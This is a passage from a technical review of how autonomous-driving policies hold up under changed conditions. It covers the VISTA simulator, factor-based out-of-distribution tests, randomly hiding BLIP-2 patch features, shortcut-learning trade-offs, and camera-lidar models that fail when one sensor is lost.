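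They also found that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. Huang and colleagues' policy, which learned from lane centre lines, may therefore have scored much lower on comfort than VAD partly because it got stuck less often.

### Driving through rebuilt recordings

CARLA draws everything with a game engine, and its images look only roughly like those from a real camera. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that starts from real recordings instead. At each step of a simulated drive, VISTA does the following.

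1. It calculates where the policy's steering and speed would take the car.
2. It finds the recorded camera frame taken closest to that position.
3. It uses the distance of each part of the image to lay the frame out in three dimensions.
4. It redraws the scene from the car's new position and heading, and gives this image to the policy.

A policy that drifts left therefore sees the road from further left, as it would on a real road. The method works only near the path the human driver took, and Amini and colleagues counted a simulated car as crashed once it was more than 2 m to the side of that path. The light and weather come from the recording, so a night test needs a recording made there at night. Amini and colleagues had about three hours of recordings, made by day and night, in sun and rain, in cities and in the country.

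VISTA can also produce training examples that no human driver would provide. The researchers started the car off-centre or at an angle, and a controller that knew its exact position in the lane supplied the correct steering. They compared a policy trained on these examples with one trained only to imitate the recordings. In daytime tests with a camera, the VISTA-trained policy had more than four times the open-loop steering error (3.01 against 0.64, in units of 0.00001), but it crashed in 0.2% of simulated drives, compared with 8% for the imitating policy. When a real car started 2 m off-centre and at a 30-degree angle, the VISTA-trained policy recovered 90% of the time, compared with 27% for the imitating policy.

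A new form of the copying problem appeared with an event camera, a sensor that reports only changes in brightness. When a car turns, the whole scene shifts across the sensor, so a policy can infer the current steering from the signal and repeat it without responding to the road. On the real car, the safety driver had to intervene 28 times on average with the imitating policy and 18 times with the VISTA-trained one. Adding random steering movements to the simulated training, so that the motion in the image no longer matched the right command, cut the average to 6.5.

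Several newer simulators also render reconstructed real scenes along the path the policy chooses. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports results on three of them, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey.

### Changing one, two or three factors

A single OOD score doesn't show which change made a policy fail. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, therefore describe every driving condition in VISTA by five factors:

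- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, fall or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other road users: cars or animals

The test conditions are sorted by k, the number of factors that differ from the training condition. For a policy trained on rural summer days in dry weather, a dry summer night in a rural area has k = 1. A snowy winter day in a rural area has k = 2, because both the season and the weather differ. If a policy was trained on several conditions, k is measured from the closest one.

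The five factors allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. For policies trained in the main condition (rural, summer, dry, day, cars), the results cover 15 of the other 95. Five of these differ from the training condition in one factor, seven in two and three in three. The tests are unevenly spread, with all the night tests in summer, all the snow on rural winter roads and all the rain in the city.

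Each policy drove 100 episodes per condition. An episode lasts 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or about 6.7 seconds, unless the car has an accident or leaves its lane. Success means completing all 200 steps. The paper also uses route completion, the share of the 200 steps completed, which gives partial credit. It labels its main results as success, but 100 pass-or-fail episodes can't produce a figure like 60.6%, so the numbers must either average several sets of episodes or include partial credit.

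Mallak and Maalouf first compared three networks trained on raw pixels from 14 recordings made in the main training condition. The fully connected network treats the image as one long list of numbers, the convolutional network slides small filters across it, and the vision transformer learns how much each patch of the image should influence the others. They then gave the transformer patch features instead of raw pixels. Patch features are lists of numbers that a large pretrained vision model computes for each small square of an image. The features came from DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, which stayed unchanged while the small transformer learned to drive. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

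| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | – | – | – | 36.9 |
| Convolutional | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Vision transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Transformer on DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| Transformer on CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

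The convolutional network, the plain transformer and the transformer on BLIP-2 features all scored 100% in the training condition, so testing only there would not have shown that one of them fails in most other conditions. The convolutional network and the transformer differed by about 17 points, and pretrained features added another 27 to 31 points.

For the policies on pretrained features, conditions with three changes were no harder than those with one, mainly because of which conditions are in each group. The policy on BLIP-2 features did worst in the city on dry summer days, with 60.6% when the other road users were cars (one change) and 63.6% when they were animals (two changes). It did better in the three conditions with three changes, none of which is a dry city by day: a snowy rural road with animals (98.7%), a city at night with animals (86.0%) and a city in rain with animals (84.8%).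 The number of changed factors is thus a poor measure of difficulty.

### Which changes did the most damage

Mallak and Maalouf also averaged the loss of success for each type of change. The loss was 31.2% from rural to urban roads, 31.0% from day to night, 10.3% when animals replaced cars, and 6.9% in rain. For changes of season, it ranged from 9.6% (summer to fall) to 84.6% (fall to spring). They recommend collecting more recordings at night and in dense cities.

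These averages combine policies that failed for different reasons. The best policy, which used BLIP-2 features, lost only about 8 points at night but 39 in the city. The average loss of 31% at night must therefore come largely from weaker policies, and pretrained features already remove most of it.

The reported loss of 6.9% in rain is not comparable with the other losses. All the rain tests are in the city, so a policy trained only on rural roads faces both changes at once. In the paper's main comparisons, rain can be the only change for just one policy, which used BLIP-2 features and had also trained on dry city streets. It scored 93.1% in the rain, and its shortfall from 100% matches the reported loss almost exactly. The low figure therefore seems to show how rain affected the best-prepared policy, whereas the figures for night and city include the weak ones. The loss of 84.6% from fall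 to spring also has a narrow basis, probably a single policy trained on one fall recording.

If the effects of the two changes added up, going from a rural day to an urban night would lower performance by about 62%. The actual drop was 28.6%, less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting at night may make important edges visible again. Differences between the roads could also explain the result. The policy on BLIP-2 features did better in the city at night (84.8%) and in the rain (80.7%) than in dry daylight (60.6%), and no property of darkness and rain obviously makes driving easier. VISTA replays recorded light, so the night scenes may come from different streets, with gentler curves or less clutter. CARLA can keep the road the same while the condition changes, as in the Fail2Drive pairs. A simulator built on recordings can do this only if someone has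 driven the same road in both conditions.

Performance fell much more when season and time of day both changed, by 81.0% from a spring day to a summer night and by 68.8% from a fall day to a summer night. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that the two factors amplify each other. But every night test is in summer, so only policies trained in another season could face both changes. The policies they describe had no pretrained features and learned from at most five recordings, which made them among the weakest in the study. Their large losses could come from this weakness as much as from an interaction between season and darkness. The results do show that the effects of single changes can't simply be added to predict the effect of a combination, but they don't yet show which combinations are inherently dangerous.

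### Sixteen frames against one

Two further policies received 16 frames instead of one, sampling every other frame at 30 frames a second, so the input covered about one second of driving. One, a transformer, had a mean success of 49.2%, compared with 57.2% for the same kind of network with a single frame. The other, a convolutional network with a memory for past frames, reached 47.0%.

| Policy | Training condition | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
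|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one frame | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Convolutional with memory, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 |

Mallak and Maalouf describe the policies with 16 frames as more resilient to the first change, since the transformer lost only half a point. But its performance had less room to fall, because it already failed in about 40% of cases in the condition it was trained in. Unfamiliar conditions were therefore not its main problem. It may have learned to copy its previous action from past frames, which Wen and colleagues found can make a policy fit its training recordings but drive badly in the same conditions. Or it may not have learned to combine the frames properly, and Mallak and Maalouf recommend aligning the frames and taking motion into account. Their experiment can't distinguish between these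 explanations, so it shows that this way of adding frames failed, but not that history is harmful under shift.

The advantage of using a single frame grew from about 3 points with one change in conditions to 12.5 points with three changes. This would be expected if the policies with 16 frames relied on a shortcut, but the evidence is weak because the group with three changes contains only three conditions.

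### More recordings or more varied ones

The paper's abstract states that going from 5 to 14 training recordings raised mean out-of-distribution (OOD) success by 11.8 points, but the comparison changes the season as well as the amount of data.

| Training recordings | Condition | Mean OOD success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rural, fall, dry, day | 51.5% |
| 5 | rural, spring, dry, day | 45.4% |
| 5 | rural, winter, snow, day | 50.9% |
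| 5 | rural, summer, dry, day | 52.4% |
| 14 | rural, summer, dry, day | 57.2% |

Of the 11.8-point difference between training on five spring recordings and on 14 summer recordings, 4.8 points come from increasing the number of summer recordings from five to 14, and the other 7 come from using summer instead of spring. A single fall recording also did better than five spring ones, which Mallak and Maalouf take as a sign that the content of the data can matter as much as its amount. This comparison is approximate because each policy's OOD average excludes its own training condition, so the averages cover slightly different tests.

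The abstract also reports that training on snowy winter roads gave the best robustness to a single change, with 97.95% success. Among the conditions listed for the other policies, the only one that differs from a snowy winter day with cars by a single factor is a snowy winter day with animals. If the same conditions were used here, the result shows only that a policy trained in snow still drove well in snow. With two changes, the winter policy scored 49.1%, about the same as the summer policy (50.0%).

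The evidence for varying the training conditions is stronger. Mallak and Maalouf trained the transformer on BLIP-2 features in one condition, then added rural summer nights, then also dry city days. Twelve test conditions have results for both the policy trained in one condition and the policy trained in three. With three training conditions, the mean rose from 78.8% to 90.4% in the four city conditions and fell slightly, from 96.8% to 95.6%, in the eight rural ones. Performance in the original training condition fell by about one point.

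Success improved mostly where the new training data resembled the test conditions. Training on city streets raised success in the city by day with animals from 63.6% to 87.5%. Adding only rural nights lowered success on rural nights with animals from 86.2% to 80.8%, but raised it on dry city days with cars from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though the new recordings contained no city. Developers who expect their cars to stay near one kind of road lose little by training on it alone. For cars that will drive more widely, recordings of a missing condition helped more than additional recordings of a familiar one.

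### What seven seconds in a simulator leave out

The best features, from BLIP-2, are far too slow for driving. Computing them and choosing an action took about 2,355 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 17 for the plain transformer. Unlike a simulator, traffic doesn't pause while the policy computes, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres before each decision. In a seven-second episode, the policy could finish only two decisions. The policy on DINO features took about 40 milliseconds, slightly more than the 33 between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. Its mean success was 84.0%, only 4.5 points lower than with BLIP-2, which makes it the more relevant result for a real car.

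The task is also narrow. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same kinds of conditions, defines it as following the lane and avoiding obstacles. A policy fails if the car crosses the lane boundary, hits or comes dangerously close to something, or points more than 30 degrees away from the lane's direction. Running a red light or ignoring another car's right of way would not count as a failure. Such a test would also leave out some of the hardest cases in Fail2Drive, such as having to recognise that a road is completely blocked and wait.

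The episodes are short, which gives small steering errors little time to build up. A one-minute drive is nine times as long. In the worst case for imitation learning, the excess penalty grows with the square of the number of decisions, so it could be 81 times as large. Episodes of a few seconds also rarely include a complete stop and restart, so they would seldom reveal cars that never restart.

Mallak and colleagues put the VISTA simulator's source recordings at about two hours of real driving. Spread evenly over the 16 test conditions, that would be seven or eight minutes for each, perhaps on a single road. Any peculiarity of that road would then become part of the measured effect of "night" or "urban". All the results on the five factors come from one research group, and the companion paper shares authors with the team that built VISTA. The order of the factors may change if another group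 repeats the tests on other roads. Mallak and Maalouf list the use of simulation and the coarseness of the factors as limitations. "Night", for example, covers both a lit avenue and an unlit lane.

The number of episodes limits the conclusions. If a policy succeeds in all 100 episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% per episode, by the usual 95% bound for events that have not yet occurred, which would mean a failure about every four minutes. Such a test can show that a policy is clearly bad in the dark, but it can't distinguish one that fails every hour from one that fails every ten years. Measuring failure rates this low requires very long stretches of driving in each condition.

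Road tests can also contradict the simulator. Amini and colleagues drove their policies for 45 km in total on a test track. Training in the VISTA simulator improved the ordinary camera and lidar policies both in simulation and on the track. For the event camera, VISTA predicted that the simulator-trained policy would stay closer to the lane centre than the imitation-trained one in five of six conditions. On the track, the simulator-trained policy needed fewer interventions but strayed further from the centre and swerved on straight roads.

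Gerstenecker and colleagues consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. A simulator can contain only the conditions its makers drew or recorded. It doesn't show how often drivers meet low sun or fog, or what a camera captures through a dirty lens, unless someone has measured these on real roads.

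## A driving policy trained with half of each image's features hidden

In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, the policies that coped best with unfamiliar conditions used patch features from BLIP-2, a large model pretrained to relate images to text. In the companion paper, *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak and colleagues discarded a random half of those features in every frame, and the policy drove better than one that received them all. They argue that the features repeat much of the same information, so a policy can fit its training data through accidental patterns among the copies, and that hiding a different half each time makes those patterns unreliable. Their driving scores are stronger evidence that the method works than that this explanation is correct.

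### How each patch comes to describe the whole image

The features come from *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system that uses models trained on internet images to improve a driving policy. Such models usually condense an image into a single list of numbers, which may show that the image contains a car but not where the car is. Steering depends on the car's location, so *Drive Anywhere* extracts a separate list, or descriptor, for each patch of the image.

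BLIP-2 processes an image with attention, the operation at the core of a transformer. In each layer, the network computes a score for every pair of patches and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each patch's new numbers are then a weighted average over all patches. Wang and colleagues changed one of these layers:

1. The model processes the image as usual up to the chosen layer.
2. To describe patch j, the program gives every patch i a mask value between 0 and 1 according to its distance from j. The value can be 1 within a fixed radius and 0 beyond it, or it can halve with each step away.
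3. The program adds (1 − mask value) × r to patch i's score, where r is a large negative number. Nearby patches keep their scores, and distant ones lose almost all their weight.
4. The rest of the model turns the new weighted average into the descriptor of patch j, and the program repeats the procedure for the next patch.

For example, if two patches would otherwise each get half the weight and one is fully masked, r = −10 reduces the masked patch's share to about 0.005%.

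The mask acts late in the network. In BLIP-2, it acts at the input to the Q-Former, the module that connects the image encoder to the language model. By then, the image has passed through many ordinary attention layers, each of which mixes information from all the patches. The mask limits which patches the last step combines, but it can't undo the earlier mixing, so the descriptor of a patch of road also contains some information about a parked van on the other side of the image.

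### 17 of 64 components

Each descriptor consists of 64 numbers. To measure how much these repeat one another, Mallak and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in which the descriptors vary most. On average over 10,000 frames, 17 of the 64 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. For the 128 of 256 patches with the largest values, 14 directions were enough. The descriptors of different patches in one frame were also strongly correlated, both positively and negatively.

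The features are clearly redundant, but this doesn't show that attention caused the redundancy. Neighbouring parts of any photograph resemble one another, and the analysis doesn't compare the features with raw pixels or with features from before the mixing. The paper's main text describes similarity maps with high similarity in many places far from the chosen patch, while the appendix says that only a few regions are strongly similar and that these share the patch's content. The appendix's description would also fit a model that simply gives similar descriptors to two pieces of road.

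Keeping 90% of the variance can also discard information that matters for driving. A distant pedestrian may cover two of the 256 patches and contribute very little to the total variance, so the information about that person could be in the remaining 10%.

### Hiding a different half in every frame

The method, stochastic patch selection, has one setting, the share of patches to keep. For every frame, the program does three things.

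1. It draws the required number of patches at random, for example 128 of 256.
2. It computes descriptors for those patches only.
3. It places them at their original positions in the grid and fills the other positions with zeros.

A small transformer then learns to steer and set the speed from this half-empty grid, while BLIP-2 stays unchanged. The program also hides patches when the policy drives, so the policy's input has the same form as in training. By contrast, Wen and colleagues hid past frames at random only during training, which barely helped their policies because the frames were available again during driving.

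The method relies on descriptors that mix information across patches. If each descriptor covered only its own patch, an object spanning two patches would be completely hidden in about a quarter of frames, and one spanning four patches in about one in 16. Because other patches' descriptors carry traces of the object, the policy may still be able to respond to it when the patches it spans are hidden.

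### What the lemma guarantees

Mallak and colleagues support the method with a mathematical result. They treat the descriptors as a table with N rows, one per patch, in which all rows are combinations of r independent directions. If the program picks m rows at random, the directions found in the sample match those of the full table to within a tolerance ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

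m ≥ C × μ × r / ε² × log(r/δ).

C is a constant that the lemma does not specify, and μ is the coherence, which measures how unevenly the directions are spread over the patches. The coherence is 1 when every patch contributes equally and rises to N/r when some direction occurs in only one patch. A random subset therefore preserves the main content if there are few directions, no direction depends on only a few patches, and the subset is large enough.

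These conditions probably don't hold in a driving scene. The lemma requires the descriptors to lie exactly in r directions, but 17 directions cover only 90% of the variance. Coherence is high when a small object appears in one or two patches, and the paper doesn't measure coherence. The formula also requires a large sample, about 396 × C patches for r = 17, perfectly even spread, a loose tolerance of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure. Keeping 128 of the image's 256 patches satisfies this only if C is below about a third.

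Even where the lemma applies, it covers only which directions occur in the table, not where they occur in the image. Swapping the descriptors of the image's left and right halves would move an obstacle to the other side of the road but leave the directions unchanged. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from the driving tests.

### Results in 14 unfamiliar conditions

The team trained the policy in VISTA, the simulator built on real recordings, on rural roads in dry summer weather, by day and with other cars. They then tested it in 14 other conditions, with 100 episodes of about 20 seconds in each. The score is the share of the episode that the car drives before it first fails to follow the lane or avoid an obstacle.

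The table gives averages of the published scores, as percentages. The policy with "cropped regions" uses software that cuts the image into regions such as "road" or "car" and then describes each crop separately.

| Policy | Training condition | Eight other rural conditions | Six city conditions | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained from scratch | 100 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 55.1 |
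| Features of cropped regions | 72 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| DINO patch features | 100 | 84.9 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Drive Anywhere (all BLIP-2 patches) | 100 | 91.9 | 74.0 | 84.2 |
| Random half of the BLIP-2 patches | 100 | 95.3 | 83.8 | 90.4 |

Hiding half of the patches improved Drive Anywhere's score in all 14 conditions, by 6.2 points on average. More than two thirds of the total gain came from the six city conditions. The largest gain was in the city on dry summer days with cars, where the score rose from 62% to 82%. Drive Anywhere had been unusually weak there, and the policy on DINO features already scored 77%. Across the city conditions, hiding patches took Drive Anywhere from worse than the DINO policy to slightly better.

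The pattern reversed when the team applied the same method to DINO features, with gains of 2 to 7 points on rural roads but only 0 to 2 points in the city. These results cover the seven conditions with animals, where the average rose from 82.7% to 86.0%. If the method removed one particular weakness, it should help in the same places with both kinds of features, unless the features have different weaknesses.

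The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to judge how much of the 6.2 points is due to chance. Codevilla and colleagues' network, for example, varied widely from run to run. Mallak and Maalouf averaged over several seeds and routes. The scores for Drive Anywhere are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so they probably come from there and not from a new training run. If that one earlier run happened to do poorly in the city, any new policy would tend to beat it.

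Drive Anywhere had also improved through changes to its training data. BLIP-2 puts images and words into the same space of numbers, so Wang and colleagues could replace image descriptors that resembled "tree" or "dark" with the descriptors of words for other things a driver might see. Training the policy on these altered scenes raised its average in unfamiliar conditions by about 5.5%, nearly as much as hiding patches did later. When Mallak and colleagues added this step to their own policy, it improved by a further 1.7%, not counting conditions where it was already nearly perfect. They compared their main result with the version of Drive Anywhere that lacked this step.

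### Nine variants and one failure

The team also trained policies with three ways of hiding patches and three shares of patches to keep. The first fills the gaps with zeros, as described above. The second removes the hidden patches, which shortens the input, and marks each remaining patch with its original position. The third also removes them but decides separately whether to hide each patch, so the number of visible patches varies from frame to frame. The table shows average scores over the 14 conditions, where Drive Anywhere averaged 84.2.

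| Share of patches kept | Zeros in the gaps | Gaps left out, fixed number | Gaps left out, each patch drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88.3 | 89.7 | 79.5 |
| 50% | 90.4 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| 30% | 88.7 | 87.5 | 89.7 |

Eight of the nine variants beat Drive Anywhere, and their average was 87.7, a gain of about 3.5 points. This is a fairer estimate of the gain than one based on the best variant's 90.4, because the team chose that variant by its score on the same 14 conditions.

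The variant that kept 70% of patches and drew each one separately scored 79.5, about ten points below the otherwise identical variant that kept a fixed number. The fixed number was 180 visible patches, while separate draws left 179 on average, usually give or take about 7. So small a difference probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap. Variation between training runs is a more plausible cause, and variation that large would exceed most of the other differences in the table. This variant did worse than Drive Anywhere only in the city, where it averaged 62.5% against 74.0%. On rural roads the two were level.

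The best share of features to keep was 50% for the first way, 70% for the second and 30% for the third. Mallak and colleagues read these as distinct trends and conclude that the best share depends on the design. Chance would also tend to produce three different rankings of the shares.

### Speed and the road trial

Hiding patches saves time because the program doesn't compute the hidden descriptors. The paper reports a 2.43-fold speed-up for the best policy, but its own measurements give 1.9. Almost all the time goes into the Q-Former, which took 2.17 seconds per frame with all patches and 1.11 seconds with half. The other steps, including 17 to 20 milliseconds for the policy, bring the totals to about 2.19 and 1.13 seconds. The 2.43 figure comes from adding the percentage gains of the separate steps, even though some of those steps take less than a millisecond.

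At 50 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in 1.13 seconds. Keeping only 30% of the patches reduces the time to about 0.73 seconds, in which the car travels 10 metres. Each patch takes roughly 9 milliseconds, so the system could compute only one or two patches per frame if it had to keep up with a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. Wang and colleagues reported a higher speed for Drive Anywhere in their car, about 3 frames a second, but even if hiding half of the patches doubled that speed, it would still be far below the camera's rate. The driving scores from the simulator don't reflect these delays.

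The team also tested the policy in a real Lexus without further training. It followed a rural road in a public park in spring. It also drove correctly in a dim underground car park with no clear lanes and many parked cars, and avoided cones and boxes there. The paper does not report the distance driven, the number of interventions by the safety driver or a comparison with another policy, so the trial shows only that the policy can drive a real car.

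Wang and colleagues' earlier road test was more informative. On a rural test track, two years after the training data was recorded, a policy trained from scratch had 7.3 failures per kilometre in lane-following and failed to avoid the obstacle in 46 of 50 attempts. Drive Anywhere had no lane-following failures and failed to avoid the obstacle once in 50 attempts. Because Drive Anywhere was nearly perfect with all its patches, a similar test could have shown little benefit from hiding them.

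### No part of the image was missing

Stochastic patch selection hides patch features only after BLIP-2 has processed the entire camera image. Dirt on half of the lens would remove information before the attention layers could spread it to other patches. The good results with half of the patches are therefore only weak evidence that the policy could cope with a partly blocked camera, and no evidence that it could cope with the loss of a whole sensor.

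The policy with cropped regions gives some idea of what happens when the information really is missing. It described each region without its surroundings and scored 72% even in the training condition, where all the other policies reached 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that cropping removed useful context, since a road cut out of a rural scene is an indistinct yellowish area. Errors in the software that divides the image into regions may also have contributed.

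The experiments also did not identify any accidental pattern that the policy stopped using. The improvement may come just from making the training task harder and more varied, as happens with many kinds of random noise. Two comparisons could have separated these explanations. One would train a policy on the same fixed half of the patches in every frame. The other would keep all the patches but reduce each descriptor to its 17 main directions, which would remove much of the redundancy without any randomness.

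Hiding features at random would not remove at least one shortcut found in this line of work. Wang and colleagues examined Drive Anywhere by replacing its image descriptors with the nearest match from a short list of words. With only "car", "road", "tree" and "sky" on the list, the policy scored 26.7%. Adding "dark" and a combined concept of car and road raised the score to 53.6%. They found that the policy used "dark" because of a flaw in the simulator, VISTA. When the car strays far from the lane centre, VISTA has no recorded image for part of the view and fills it with black pixels. The policy uses this blackness as a sign that it has drifted, a sign that doesn't exist on real roads.

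The black area covers many patches. If it covers ten, all ten are hidden in only about one frame in a thousand, and the policy can rely on blackness in the other frames. Random hiding therefore makes any single patch unreliable but does little to stop the policy from using a cue that fills a large part of the image.

### Does closing one shortcut open another?

If a developer makes one shortcut useless, the model still has to fit its training data, and it may come to rely on the real cause or on another shortcut.

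Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, observed such a trade-off in contrastive learning, where a network learns without labels to recognise that two altered versions of a picture belong together and that other pictures do not. The researchers used artificial pictures that differed in colour, shape and texture, and measured how well each of these features could be read from the trained network's output. Colour was an easy way to tell the pictures apart, and among 33 networks, those that did better on the training task represented colour better but shape and texture worse.

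They then made the task harder, for instance by comparing each picture mainly with similar ones. Shape and texture improved, but colour got worse. In MIT News' *Avoiding shortcut solutions in artificial intelligence*, Robinson said that the network almost seemed to forget the simpler features. The paper proves, in an idealised case, that if all the pictures in a comparison have the same colour, the best possible network discards colour because it can't help to tell them apart.

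Their remedy was to train on the original task and, at the same time, on an altered version in which the program shifts the network's outputs so that the features it currently relies on are less useful. This improved all three features together. On photographs, the altered task alone did about as well as ordinary training, and only the combination did better. On a set of 100 classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at best, a much smaller effect than in the artificial pictures.

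Classifiers trained with labels show a similar trade-off. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset made by pasting cars onto backgrounds. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows the accuracy under the training mix and how many points it fell when one or both cues did not match the car.

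| Training method | Accuracy, training mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Random squares of the image blanked out (Cutout) | 97.8 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| Part of another image pasted in (CutMix) | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Reweighted using background labels (gDRO) | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Reweighted using object labels (gDRO) | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
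| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the harm from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the harm from a misleading background. Cutout, the method most like hiding random patches, made almost no difference. Unlike the driving method, it hides pixels rather than features, and only during training. Last Layer Ensemble, proposed by Li and colleagues, trains a separate final layer for each known type of shortcut and weights the layers according to the kind of change it detects in an image. It handled both cues, but only because its developers knew the shortcuts in advance.

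Pretraining on large collections didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found that a transparent watermark across a photograph made many models more likely to classify it as a carton, because photographs of cartons on the web often have one. The standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% when every test image had a watermark. Several models pretrained on much larger collections were less affected by the watermark but depended more on the background.

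### When it happens, and who is worse off

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out the conditions for this effect in a simple model. Each cue pushes the decision one way or the other, and the sum of the pushes determines the answer. A cue that was right with probability p in training pushes with a strength equal to the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

In the example from the start, the pedestrian's outline was right 90% of the time in training, which gives a strength of 2.20, and the street sign was right 95% of the time, which gives 2.94. Suppose a bus stop was also a cue, right 85% of the time, with a strength of 1.73. Closing a cue means making it random in training, so its strength falls to zero. The table shows the sum when the pedestrian's outline is right. The policy acts correctly when the sum is positive.

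| Shortcut closed | Only the sign misleads | Only the bus stop misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.99 | +3.41 | −2.48 |
| Bus stop | −0.75 | +5.14 | −0.75 |
| Sign | +3.93 | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Both | +2.20 | +2.20 | +2.20 |

Closing the bus stop alone does harm where only the sign misleads, because the bus stop, though a wrong reason to brake, had been outweighing the sign. In the worst situation, where both mislead, every closure improves the sum or leaves it unchanged, and Alavi proves that this always holds in the model. Closing the sign is enough here, since the pedestrian then outweighs the bus stop. The strongest shortcut should be closed first.

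Experiments with real networks mostly gave the same result. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Closing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Closing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. The lowest group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background closed, 85.8% with the watermark closed and 98.2% with both closed. In another test with eight shortcuts, closing four lowered accuracy by about 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

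The UrbanCars results show the same pattern. Correcting for one cue worsened performance when only the other cue was misleading, but reduced the loss from 69 points to about 55 when both were. In *MiMu* (2025), however, the stronger shortcut did not always take over, and models with several shortcuts available often performed between the models that had only one. The paper suggests that a weak shortcut can dilute the effect of a strong one, but leaves open how shortcuts interact.

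Two of Alavi's findings bear on random hiding. A shortcut loses its influence only if training randomizes it in every example. When the simulations altered only half of the examples, the randomized shortcuts kept some of their weight, so hiding patches half of the time removes a shortcut's influence only partly at best. An alteration can also damage the real cue while the label stays the same. With the background randomized, altering the bird itself in just 5% of the training examples cut the lowest group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Similarly, random hiding can remove every patch of an obstacle while the policy is still trained to swerve. The policy must then learn to swerve from something else, perhaps the obstacle's traces in other patches or a coincidence.

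Choosing patches by their content might avoid this, and Mallak and colleagues name it as future work. *PatchGen* (2026) does so for image classification, using a network that learns which patches to keep. Accuracy held up when only the chosen patches remained and fell sharply when they were replaced. The network could still choose a misleading patch, since it learns which ones to keep from the same data.

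The driving results show possible signs of a trade-off. The policy with half of its patches hidden improved in all 14 conditions, but some variants did not. The variant that drew each patch separately and kept 30% gained 13 points over Drive Anywhere on dry city days with cars but lost 8 on rural nights with animals, though run-to-run variation could explain that loss. When Wang and colleagues replaced "tree" and "dark" descriptors, scores also improved most in the city and fell on rural nights, by 2.5% and 5.1%. They attribute the drops to the low light, which makes replacing everything "dark" especially error-prone.

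The 14 conditions can't settle the question because each one changes many cues at once. A night scene has different colours, shadows, contrast and visible distance, so a policy that replaced one shortcut with another could still score higher on average. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the usual tests of such remedies have a related weakness, because they mainly check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, not whether it uses meaningful features instead. Paired routes that differ in a single object, as in Fail2Drive, would be a better test of a policy trained on random patches, but Mallak and colleagues did not run one.

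## Driving models that lose a camera or lidar while driving

Training with hidden patches removes only part of the camera's input, but a car on the road can lose a whole sensor, for instance when mud covers the lidar or a camera cable fails. A model that receives both camera and lidar data could in principle keep working with either one. In tests, many such models fail when they lose one particular sensor, even though a simpler model can work with the other alone.

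### Why the remaining sensor is not enough

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar features on one bird's-eye-view grid to find road users and other objects. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that is high if a detector finds most objects, in the right places, with few false alarms. BEVFusion scored 66.9 with both sensors and 56.2 without cameras, about the same as a detector built for lidar alone (56.3). Without lidar it scored 0.0. A detector trained on cameras alone scored 32.6, so the images contained useful information that BEVFusion couldn't use without lidar.

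Researchers call this modality dominance. Training adjusts the camera and lidar branches to reduce a shared error. Lidar measures distance directly, so its branch reduces the error sooner. Once the combined output is nearly right, little error remains to train the camera branch, so it learns to make small corrections to the lidar branch's output but can't produce a complete output alone. Bayat and colleagues saw the same effect in their memorisation experiments. *Multi-modal Experts Network for Autonomous Driving* described the problem in 2020 as overfitting to "the simplest and most informative input".

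A model can fail when it loses one sensor even if neither sensor is dominant. *MSNN-LINet* (2026) describes a network trained on colour and depth images that reached about 95% training accuracy with both. Each branch alone reached only about 20%, so the branches had learned to work only together.

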